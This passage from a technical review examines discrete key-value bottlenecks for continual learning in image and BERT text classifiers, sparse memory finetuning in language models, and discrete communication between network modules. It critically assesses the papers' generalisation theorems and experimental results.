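- the average loss on the training examples;
- a sampling term that shrinks as the number of examples $n$ grows, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$;
- the average change in loss that the shift causes;
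- a penalty for the model's flexibility, which applies only to models without the bottleneck.

The third term is zero for the bottleneck if every shifted input still selects the same keys, because the model then retrieves the same values and makes the same prediction. In the example, a shift from $(2, 1)$ to $(2.1, 0.6)$ changes neither the key nor the prediction. A shift to $(1, 1.1)$ selects the other key, and the prediction changes from cat to dog.

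Keeping every key is a strong condition with 256 codebooks. Träuble and colleagues argue that random projections help because each one discards most directions, so changes along those directions don't affect its output. This is true of a single projection, but 256 projections to 14 numbers each produce 3,584 numbers in total, more than the 2,048 in the encoder's output. A change that doesn't affect one codebook's projection will generally affect others, though it may be too small to alter their keys.

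The sampling term also contains a constant that grows with the number of key combinations in use. With this many codebooks, nearly every image could have its own combination, and the term would then exceed the largest possible loss. The theorem explains why the bottleneck can resist small shifts, but it probably gives no useful numerical bound for the models in the experiments.

The bound doesn't rule out forgetting either. A model that had forgotten its first classes would have a high average loss on the training examples, and the bound would still hold. The argument that the model doesn't forget rests on the local updates and on experiments.

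### Image experiments

The main test used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The model trained on the classes two at a time, with 2,000 passes through each pair. It could not store old images and received no signal when a new pair began. Träuble and colleagues set the keys using a different dataset, usually CIFAR-100.

| Dataset | Stages of two classes | Encoder | Final accuracy |
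|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | ConvMixer | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | ResNet-50, trained with labels | 81.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | Vision transformer, trained with CLIP | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | ResNet-50 (double width), trained with SwAV | 66.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | ResNet-50, trained with DINO | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | ResNet-50, trained with labels | 54.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | Vision transformer, trained with CLIP | 64% |
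| ImageNet | 500 | Vision transformer, trained with CLIP | 49.0% |

CLIP trains an encoder on images with captions, while SwAV and DINO use images alone. The quality of the encoder accounts for a spread of 29 points on CIFAR-10.

The best earlier method for this setting, SDMLP, reached 71% on CIFAR-10 with the same ConvMixer encoder. Linear classifiers and small MLPs forgot badly, and adding weight decay did not help.

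The strongest evidence against forgetting is that the order of the data barely mattered. On ImageNet, training on all the classes together reached 49.9% accuracy, less than one percentage point above training in 500 stages. On CIFAR-10, the values learned in the two ways differed by 2% to 3%. Träuble and colleagues partly credit their optimiser, plain gradient descent without momentum, which gives each value roughly the same updates in either order.

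The bottleneck is reportedly slightly less accurate than a linear classifier trained on all classes at once, and it uses more memory. On CIFAR-10, its values contain about 10.5 million numbers, compared with about 20,000 weights for a linear classifier on ResNet-50. If each value also has one number per class on ImageNet, the total is about a billion.

The experiments also lack a simple baseline, the nearest-mean classifier. *Foundation Models as Class-Incremental Learners for Dermatological Image Classification* (2025) uses one on skin images. This classifier averages the frozen encoder's vectors for each class and assigns a new image to the class with the closest average. Adding a class doesn't change the other averages, so it causes errors on old classes only when the new average is closer to their images. A million key-value pairs can represent a class that forms several separate clusters,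 which one average can't, but Träuble and colleagues did not measure how much this helps. Newer methods for frozen encoders have since appeared. *TAP* (2026) reports a final accuracy of 80.6% averaged over nine datasets with frozen CLIP encoders and no stored images, although its datasets differ from those in the table.

Local storage also makes it possible to delete what a model has learned. In *Low Compute Unlearning via Sparse Representations*, Shah, Träuble and colleagues (2023) recorded which key-value pairs the images of one class were matched to, then made those keys impossible to select. The images were then matched to other keys, whose values contained little information about their class. They report that this worked as well as or better than SCRUB, a method that retrains the model, and required almost no computation. They note that the frozen encoder might retain information about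 the deleted class.

### Text classification with BERT

In *Efficient Continual Learning for Small Language Models with a Discrete Key-Value Bottleneck* (2025), Diera, Galke and colleagues placed the bottleneck after a frozen BERT, a transformer that encodes text but doesn't generate it. BERT outputs a vector of 768 numbers per token. Instead of using random projections, they cut this vector into segments, which at a key width of 12 gives 64 segments per token.

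The best design looked up values for every token and then averaged them. On a dataset of posts from 20 newsgroups, learned all at once, this gave 73.5% accuracy, compared with 55.9% for averaging the tokens before the lookup, which leaves only 64 lookups for a whole text. Adding a trained linear layer after the values raised the accuracy to 77.8%, above a linear classifier on frozen BERT (72.1%) but below fine-tuning all of BERT (84.1%).

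They then tested continual learning on three sequences of tasks: reviews of ten types of product, ten pairs of newsgroup topics, and four kinds of language task, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The table gives the average accuracy after the last task. The bottleneck rows are for the version without the linear layer, which usually did better here. EWC penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and CTR adds modules for each task.

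| Method | Reviews | Newsgroups | Four task types | Seconds per pass (newsgroups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, all weights trained | 88.5% | 54.0% | 62.1% | 8.9 |
| Frozen BERT, only the output stage trained | 87.4% | 96.4% | 71.9% | 1.9 |
| EWC | 86.2% | 96.8% | 66.5% | 2.3 |
| CTR | 88.7% | 95.5% | 72.7% | 195.2 |
| Bottleneck, keys set on all the tasks' texts | 83.9% | 97.1% | 69.7% | 2.0 |
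| Bottleneck, keys set on Wikipedia | 82.1% | 96.3% | 68.8% | 2.0 |
| Bottleneck, keys updated before each task | 81.0% | 59.7% | 58.1% | 2.0 |

These results give little reason to prefer the bottleneck to a frozen BERT with an ordinary output stage. In the newsgroup and mixed-task tests, each task had its own output stage and the model was given the task each text came from, which removes most of the difficulty. On reviews, the bottleneck did worse than every baseline. Diera and colleagues suggest that storing knowledge separately for different inputs, which prevents forgetting, also stops the model from applying what it learned from book reviews to camera reviews.

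In the last row, updating the keys before each task lowered the newsgroups score by 37 points, probably because the values the model had already learned stayed attached to keys that had since moved. Keys from Wikipedia did nearly as well as keys from the tasks' own texts, so a user doesn't need to have the data for future tasks. Setting them took 469 seconds, as long as about 230 training passes on the newsgroup task, but the same keys can be reused for any later task.

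In a harder test, the model chose among all the classes without knowing the task. On R8, where the model learns eight news topics one at a time, frozen BERT ended at 3.4%, a method that replays stored examples at 16.7%, and the bottleneck at 81% to 82%. However, two topics dominate the test set. Every model scored 31.8% after the first topic, presumably by giving every story that label, and frozen BERT scored 49.5% after the third. A model that got only those two topics right would therefore score 81.3%, so the bottleneck may have learned little about the other six. On a version with 52 topics, the bottleneck reached at most 47.8%.

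### How wide the keys should be, and how many

Both groups found that keys of 8 to 12 numbers worked best. Very short keys crowd different inputs together, so unrelated classes share keys and overwrite each other's values. Long keys occupy a much larger space, so the same number of them leaves parts of it uncovered.

Accuracy rose with the number of pairs in both studies, with diminishing returns. In the image experiments, using a quarter as many pairs lowered accuracy only slightly. With 256 pairs or fewer per codebook, training in stages became worse than training on everything at once, as expected if more classes share keys. About 28% of the pairs in the ResNet-50 model were never selected. This is much less serious than codebook collapse during training, and the unused pairs may be useful for later data.

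### Moving the idea into a language model's layers

The key-value bottleneck sits after an encoder that is no longer being trained. Copying it into every layer of a transformer would remove one of its main protections, because values learned at layer 1 would change the input to layer 2, which could then select different keys. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) calls this key drift. In its analysis, any update to an earlier layer changes the inputs of later layers, so their outputs can change even if their own weights don't. Drift too small to change which key is nearest wouldn't affect a discrete lookup, but larger drift would make it fetch the wrong value.

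The closest successful design, from *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025), replaces the MLP block in layer 12 of 22 of a 1.3-billion-parameter language model with a memory of one million key-value pairs. For each token, every lookup selects 32 pairs, and the layer combines their values with continuous weights. The rest of the model stays continuous, so the memory does not act as a bottleneck.

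Training only the values that the new text selected still caused forgetting, because some pairs serve general purposes such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore ranked each pair by

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\,\log\frac{|B|+1}{b(i)+1}$$

where $c(i)$ is how often the current batch selected pair $i$, $|B|$ is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison (1,000), and $b(i)$ is how many of those selected the pair. The logarithm is 0.001 for a pair that 999 of the 1,000 batches use, and 4.6 for a pair that only 9 use. Training changed only the values of the 500 highest-ranked pairs.

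After the model learned 1,000 new facts by updating its memory, its score on a separate question-answering test fell by 11%, compared with 89% for full fine-tuning and 71% for LoRA. Part of the difference comes from the optimiser, since Lin and colleagues used plain gradient descent for the memory and AdamW for the other methods. Updating the memory still caused less forgetting when all three methods used AdamW. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such memories to models pretrained without them and also reports little forgetting.

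*InduceKV* (2026) adds new knowledge to every layer of a multimodal language model without changing any of its weights. It stores fixed keys with small packets of data that the model's attention layers can read.

A single code preserves the fine detail of an input poorly. *Parametric Multimodal User Memory* (2026) tried to recognise 300 people by storing one code for each face. This method identified the right person about 6% to 7% of the time with every codebook size from 128 to 1,024, against 73% for a search over the encoder's continuous vectors. The result doesn't carry over directly to the bottleneck of Träuble and colleagues, which combines 256 codes and only has to separate classes, but it suggests that their design would be poor at telling individuals apart.

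Träuble and colleagues did not aim for readable codes. When each value has one number per class, a reader can see which class a pair pushes the prediction towards, but not why. The keys are points in a random projection of the encoder's output, so there is no particular reason for a key to correspond to a concept such as fur or wheels. Labelling the keys would require reading the inputs that select each one, as Tamkin and colleagues did for their codes. Neither the image study nor the text study attempted this.

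## Does passing only discrete codes between modules improve generalisation and robustness?

The key-value bottleneck places its codes at one point, after a frozen encoder, while discrete communication, the other design meant for generalisation, places them wherever one part of a network sends information to another. In *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication*, Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2021) compare this to language. Two people may picture different animals when they hear "cat", but they understand each other because they share the word. Liu's group expected a shared list of codes to work the same way inside a network, so that a part could respond correctly to a familiar code in a new situation.

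### One vocabulary for every part

The method splits a message of $N$ numbers into $G$ equal segments, like the grouped MLP codebooks in codebook features. The difference is that all segments of all messages share one codebook, and each segment becomes the single nearest code by ordinary distance:

$$q(a) = [\,c_{i_1};\,c_{i_2};\,\dots;\,c_{i_G}\,], \qquad i_g = \arg\min_i \|a_g - c_i\|$$

With $G = 2$ and the four codes from the earlier examples, the message $(3, 1, 0, 2)$ splits into the segments $(3, 1)$ and $(0, 2)$. The first is nearest to $(1, 0)$ and the second to $(0, 1)$, so the receiving part gets $(1, 0, 0, 1)$. The codebook stores only eight numbers but can produce 16 messages.

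Training follows the VQ-VAE, with the straight-through estimator, the same two extra losses and the same commitment weight. The codes start at k-means centres.

Liu and colleagues tried this in three kinds of network:

- In a transformer, the codebook acts on the attention output of the last two layers, so that $h' = h + q(\text{attention}(h))$. It comes after the layer has combined its heads, so a segment doesn't correspond to a head as a codebook does in codebook features.
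- In a graph neural network, each node represents an object, and each edge carries information about a pair of objects. The codebook replaces the sum of all the edge vectors that reach a node, just before the node updates its own state.
- In a modular recurrent network called RIMs (recurrent independent mechanisms), several small networks read a sequence together, and only some of them update at each step. They exchange information through attention, and the codebook replaces what each one receives.

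In all three, each part keeps its own continuous state, and only what it receives from the others has to pass through the codebook.

### What the theory promises

Liu and colleagues offer a theorem as justification. It concerns the gap between a network's average loss on $n$ training examples and its average loss on new examples from the same source. For the share of the loss that comes from any one message, the gap is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no larger than

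$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{G\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the largest value the loss can take. The proof is short. The loss is the same every time the network sends a given message, so the only source of error is that the message may turn up more or less often in training than it should. A standard inequality limits that error for one message, and allowing for all $C^G$ possible messages adds $\ln(C^G) = G\ln C$.

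Without a codebook, the corresponding bound is

$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{N\ln(4\sqrt{nN}) + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} + \frac{\varsigma R}{\sqrt n}$$

where $R$ is the greatest length a message can have and $\varsigma$ reflects how sharply the loss changes when a message changes slightly. The width $N$ has taken the place of $G\ln C$, and there is a new term for sensitivity to noise.

Their example is the sentence "John owns a car", which has 15 characters from an alphabet of 30 symbols, so $G = 15$, $C = 30$ and $G\ln C = 51$. They compare it with a continuous message of about 100,000 numbers. For 10,000 training examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is $0.05\alpha$ with codes. Without codes, the first term of the bound alone is $7.7\alpha$, which is uninformative because the gap could never be that large.

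The bound gives one useful prediction about design. Doubling the number of segments raises $G\ln C$ from 51 to 102, while doubling the number of codes raises it only to 61. But $G\ln C$ is the channel capacity in different units (51 nats are 74 bits), so this term is small for any narrow channel with a finite number of messages. The only advantage specific to discrete codes is that the bound has no noise term.

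The theorem is much weaker than the example suggests, because it covers one message at a time and small errors on many messages can add up to a large one. Liu and colleagues prove a second bound for the whole loss in an appendix, but it contains $C^G$ instead of its logarithm. With 15 segments and 30 codes, $C^G$ is about $10^{22}$, so the bound becomes informative only after about $4 \times 10^{22}$ training examples. The continuous version is even worse, but we can't conclude anything about a real network from either bound. A network that sends only a few of the possible messages could have a much smaller gap than the bound allows.

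Unlike the key-value theorem, both theorems also assume that new examples come from the same source as the training data. They therefore can't explain success on unfamiliar kinds of input, which is the main thing the experiments test. A small gap doesn't guarantee good predictions either, since a network that always sent the same message would have a tiny gap but be useless.

Small noise usually leaves the chosen codes unchanged, as with the keys in a key-value bottleneck, but a codebook amplifies noise near the boundary between two codes. If a segment is a single number and two codes sit at 0 and 1, noise that moves the segment from 0.45 to 0.55 changes the code from 0 to 1, a change ten times as large as the noise. The more segments a message has, the more likely it is that at least one code changes. If each segment independently keeps its code 99% of the time, a 15-segment message stays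 unchanged 86% of the time. At 95% per segment, that falls to 46%.

### Tests on unfamiliar data

In most of their experiments, Liu and colleagues tested networks on data that differed from the training data. In one, graph networks learned to predict how objects move when pushed around a small grid, training on scenes with five objects and testing on scenes with two or three. In another, a physics simulation of three balls, the test balls were smaller than the training balls. In both experiments, the networks with codes predicted the changed scenes better than those without.

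Liu and colleagues also trained graph networks to predict movement in eight Atari games and tested them on stretches of play that began at a different frame. The score is the share of cases in which the predicted next state is the closest match to the true one. With discrete codes, it rose from 0.14 to 0.30 in Pong, from 0.20 to 0.29 in Alien and from 0.05 to 0.08 in Space Invaders. Bank Heist and Double Dunk improved by only 0.02 and 0.01, though both gains were statistically significant. Boxing, Berzerk and Ms. Pac-Man showed no reliable gain. The paper counts six significant improvements, but only five of its p-values are below 0.05.

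The modular recurrent network learned to add up numbers in a sequence that ended with 500 filler tokens. When tested with 1,000 filler tokens, the version with discrete codes did considerably better than the one without. The network was also trained on 14 by 14 pixel images of handwritten digits, which it read pixel by pixel. Codes helped moderately at other resolutions, mostly those furthest from 14 by 14.

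Only one experiment used a transformer. The task, Sort-of-CLEVR, shows simple coloured shapes and asks questions about one object or about relations between several.

| Model | Three objects | Two objects | One object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, continuous | 57.3% | 76.0% | 97.8% |
| Codes, $G = 16$ | 61.3% | 84.0% | 98.0% |
| Codes, $G = 8$ | 62.7% | 88.0% | 98.8% |
| Codes, $G = 1$ | 58.5% | 80.5% | 98.5% |

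Codes helped most on questions about relations, which require the transformer's positions to exchange information. With $G = 1$, accuracy on two-object questions varied by about 7.5 points between runs, more than the discrete model's lead over the continuous one. Liu and colleagues describe no difference between the training and test data, so the result is evidence that codes improved a transformer on a small reasoning task, but not that they made it more robust to changes in the data.

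The choice of tasks also favours the method. Liu and colleagues picked tasks in which communication between parts matters and the information exchanged could be described in discrete terms, such as whether something blocks an object's path. They acknowledge that the method can't help where communication is unimportant. They also tuned the settings for each shifted test on another shifted version of the task, for example scenes with four objects. That is legitimate, but it isn't possible without knowing how the data will change. Codes beat the baseline over a wide range of $G$ and $C$, so careful tuning probably doesn't explain the gains.

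Putting the codebook elsewhere worked less well. In the adding task, quantizing the recurrent network's inputs or its state updates was better than having no codebook but much worse than quantizing the communication. In the graph networks, quantizing each edge before the sum gave much worse and more erratic results than quantizing the sum. Choosing codes by Gumbel-softmax instead of by distance also gave worse results.

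### Letting each message choose its bottleneck

A fixed bottleneck gives every message the same capacity, although a scene with two objects presumably takes fewer codes to describe than a scene with ten. *Adaptive Discrete Communication Bottlenecks with Dynamic Vector Quantization* (Liu, Lamb and colleagues, 2022) instead selects a quantizer for each message from a pool, in which each quantizer has its own codebook and its own values of $G_t$ and $C_t$. A small layer compares the message with a learned key for each quantizer, and Gumbel-softmax picks one. Training adds a penalty proportional to $G_t\ln C_t$ to discourage always picking the widest quantizer.

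The paper tests two versions. In the flat version, the chosen quantizer acts directly on the message. In the hierarchical version, the quantizers form a chain from the most segments to the fewest, each quantizing the output of the one before, and the network selects which quantizer's output to use. Adding a continuous option to the pool also helped on some tasks. The penalty treated this option as a codebook with a billion codes.

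The accompanying theorem replaces the fixed $\sqrt{G\ln C}$ with an average over the quantizers the network used, which can be smaller. It also adds a penalty that grows with the size of the pool, so an unlimited choice of bottlenecks wouldn't help. It has the same weaknesses as the earlier theorem, including the restriction to one message at a time.

The visual tasks were again predicting movement, in seven Atari games and the grid of shapes. Higher scores are better.

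| Task | Continuous | Fixed codes | Adaptive, flat | Adaptive, hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 0.130 | 0.152 | 0.170 | 0.177 |
| Bank Heist | 0.397 | 0.371 | 0.406 | 0.414 |
| Berzerk | 0.436 | 0.584 | 0.630 | 0.580 |
| Boxing | 0.873 | 0.908 | 0.929 | 0.957 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.152 | 0.135 | 0.054 | 0.057 |
| Pong | 0.169 | 0.201 | 0.205 | 0.225 |
| Shapes | 0.674 | 0.672 | 0.664 | 0.692 |
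| Space Invaders | 0.138 | 0.199 | 0.258 | 0.232 |

Liu and colleagues report that adaptive quantization beat fixed quantization on seven of the eight tasks, but this counts the better of two adaptive versions on each task. Each version alone won on six. The reported error ranges for fixed and adaptive codes overlap on every task except Berzerk, where the flat version was better, and Ms. Pac-Man, where both adaptive versions scored less than half as much as the fixed one.

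The table is also a partial check on the 2021 results. Continuous messages did better than fixed codes in Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man, where fixed codes had come out ahead in 2021, and narrowly better on the shapes. The absolute scores differ a lot between the two papers (0.82 and 0.40 for continuous messages in Bank Heist), so the setups can't have been identical. The 2022 paper also does not describe a shift between training and test data. Still, small gains from codes don't seem to hold reliably when the setup changes.

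The other two tests used cooperating agents that each saw only part of their world. In one, three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding. In the other, a team had to avoid moving ghosts. Each agent broadcast an encoding of what it saw and passed the combined messages it received through a codebook. Both adaptive versions beat fixed codes on the landmark task. On the ghost task, the hierarchical version beat fixed codes and the flat version tied with them.

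However, the comparison gave the adaptive bottleneck more capacity. The fixed codebook had one segment of 16 codes, so it passed 4 bits per message, the smallest capacity in the adaptive pool. The largest, four segments with 256 codes each, passes 32 bits. A fixed bottleneck of 16 or 32 bits might have done just as well, in which case the advantage came from the extra capacity, not from choosing a setting for each message.

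Across the eight visual tasks, the network unexpectedly tended to select tighter bottlenecks where its predictions were poor. Liu and colleagues can't say whether hard tasks benefit from a tighter constraint or whether the network failed to select enough capacity. The second explanation may apply to Ms. Pac-Man, which had the lowest adaptive scores. The network did select more segments and larger codebooks when messages were hard to quantize accurately.

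### Discrete inputs to a vision transformer

The most detailed evidence on shifted data in a transformer comes from an image model with the codebook at its input instead of between its modules. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. In *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness*, Mao, Jiang and colleagues (2021) argue that these models rely too much on local texture, such as fur, and too little on shape. They trained a VQ-VAE-style autoencoder without labels to reconstruct images, then used its frozen encoder to assign each patch one of 1,024 codes (10 bits). The transformer received either the codes alone or each code joined to a narrow embedding of the patch's pixels. All the transformer's layers stayed continuous.

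The models were trained on ImageNet and tested on seven datasets that differ from it. The last column is a control that replaces the codes with continuous features from a network with the same architecture as the encoder. It shows the best result from six feature widths.

| Test images | Pixels only | Codes only | Codes and pixels | Continuous features and pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (no shift) | 78.7 | 78.7 | 79.5 | 78.6 |
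| Art and cartoons | 38.2 | 48.8 | 44.8 | 35.0 |
| Repainted in other textures | 10.4 | 22.2 | 19.4 | 10.5 |
| Sketches | 28.6 | 39.1 | 34.6 | 25.5 |
| Unusual angles and backgrounds | 28.7 | 30.3 | 30.6 | 28.4 |
| Newly collected photographs | 67.3 | 66.5 | 68.1 | 66.0 |
| Photographs that fool classifiers | 16.9 | 14.8 | 17.2 | 16.5 |
| Corrupted images (error, lower is better) | 53.5 | 55.2 | 46.2 | 57.6 |

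Using codes alone raised accuracy by 10 to 12 points on images that keep an object's shape but change its texture, and lowered it on three of the other collections. The loss on photographs that fool classifiers makes sense, because many of them contain small objects, which the autoencoder's codes drop. Adding the pixels back turned the losses into gains but reduced the advantage on sketches and art. When Mao and colleagues trained first on a dataset about eleven times larger, the combination did slightly worse than pixels alone on the photographs that fool classifiers. Accuracy there was 46.6% with pixels only, 45.0% with codes and pixels, and 36.6% with codes only.

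A separate test supports their explanation. On images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, people identify the object by its shape 96% of the time. The plain transformer did so 42% of the time, the one with codes and pixels 62%, and the one with continuous features about 30%. So the codes seem to protect against changes in the kind of detail they discard, but there is little reason to expect them to protect against other changes.

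*Remember what you did?* (2026) makes the same general claim about a robot controller with a memory of its past movements. It reports that giving the continuous memory directly to the part that chooses actions hurt generalisation, so the controller replaces the memory with its nearest code, and that part receives no other information about the past. Among papers on language models, Diera and colleagues cite both of Liu's papers as showing better generalisation, but their own experiments measure forgetting. The Wikipedia results of Tamkin and colleagues come from the same kind of text as the fine-tuning data, so they don't show whether a codebook would help a language model with unfamiliar text.

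### Discreteness or a narrower channel?

Replacing continuous messages with codes reduces the information the channel carries and limits the receiving module to a finite set of vectors. Either change could help with unfamiliar data, and few of these experiments separate them. The control by Mao and colleagues rules out the possibility that just any extra features would have helped, but it doesn't test a narrow continuous channel, because its continuous features were 64 to 640 numbers wide and the pixels were still there. Making the codebook eight times larger, which widens the channel from 10 to 13 bits per patch, changed accuracy by less than two points on every collection.

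Familiar messages can't be the whole explanation either. With 15 segments and 30 codes, there are so many possible messages that the receiving module will keep getting new combinations, which it can only handle by generalising over the individual codes. In the Sort-of-CLEVR test, eight segments worked better than one, even though $G = 1$ allows only $C$ possible messages. This may be because one code couldn't carry enough information. *Task-Driven Discrete Representation Learning* (2025) derives a similar trade-off between the best accuracy a discrete representation allows and the number of examples needed to learn from it.

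A more direct attempt comes from reinforcement learning. In *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Meyer, White and Machado (2023) trained small networks to predict what would happen next in simple grid worlds. The networks received codes from a VQ-VAE either as the usual code vectors or as one-hot vectors, which have a 1 in the position of the chosen code and zeros everywhere else. The networks predicted far better with the one-hot vectors. Both forms are discrete and carry exactly the same information, so neither discreteness nor channel width can explain the difference. Meyer and colleagues attribute it to the one-hot vectors being sparse and binary, though they didn't test those two properties separately.

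The form in which codes are passed may matter because a linear layer that receives a one-hot vector in effect looks up a separate learned vector for each code, so it can respond quite differently to two similar codes. A layer that receives code vectors starts from the similarities built into the codebook. Liu's networks pass on code vectors, the form that did worse in the grid worlds, so they may have benefited less than they could have.

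Meyer's group also changed the layout of the grid worlds every so often and measured the reward that agents collected per layout. Agents with ordinary continuous representations averaged 382 in one world and 866 in the other. One-hot codes raised this to 674 and 1,324. Sparse continuous representations reached 574 and 1,033, so sparsity alone may account for between a third and two thirds of the gain. In the prediction experiments, codes helped when the predicting network was small, but the difference disappeared once it was large enough to model the world almost perfectly. If that holds elsewhere, codes should help most where a network is too small for its task.

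The gain from discrete communication is probably real on tasks that suit it, and a narrower channel is unlikely to be the only cause. But the evidence that discreteness itself matters is weak, since Gumbel-softmax also sends discrete choices and did worse, and sparse continuous vectors recovered a good part of the benefit in Meyer's experiments. None of these studies compared discrete codes with a continuous channel of the same capacity. A message of 15 codes from a list of 30 carries at most 74 bits, so the continuous network could send 15 numbers with enough added noise to leave about five bits in each. One could then train both networks on the same task and test them on the same unfamiliar data.
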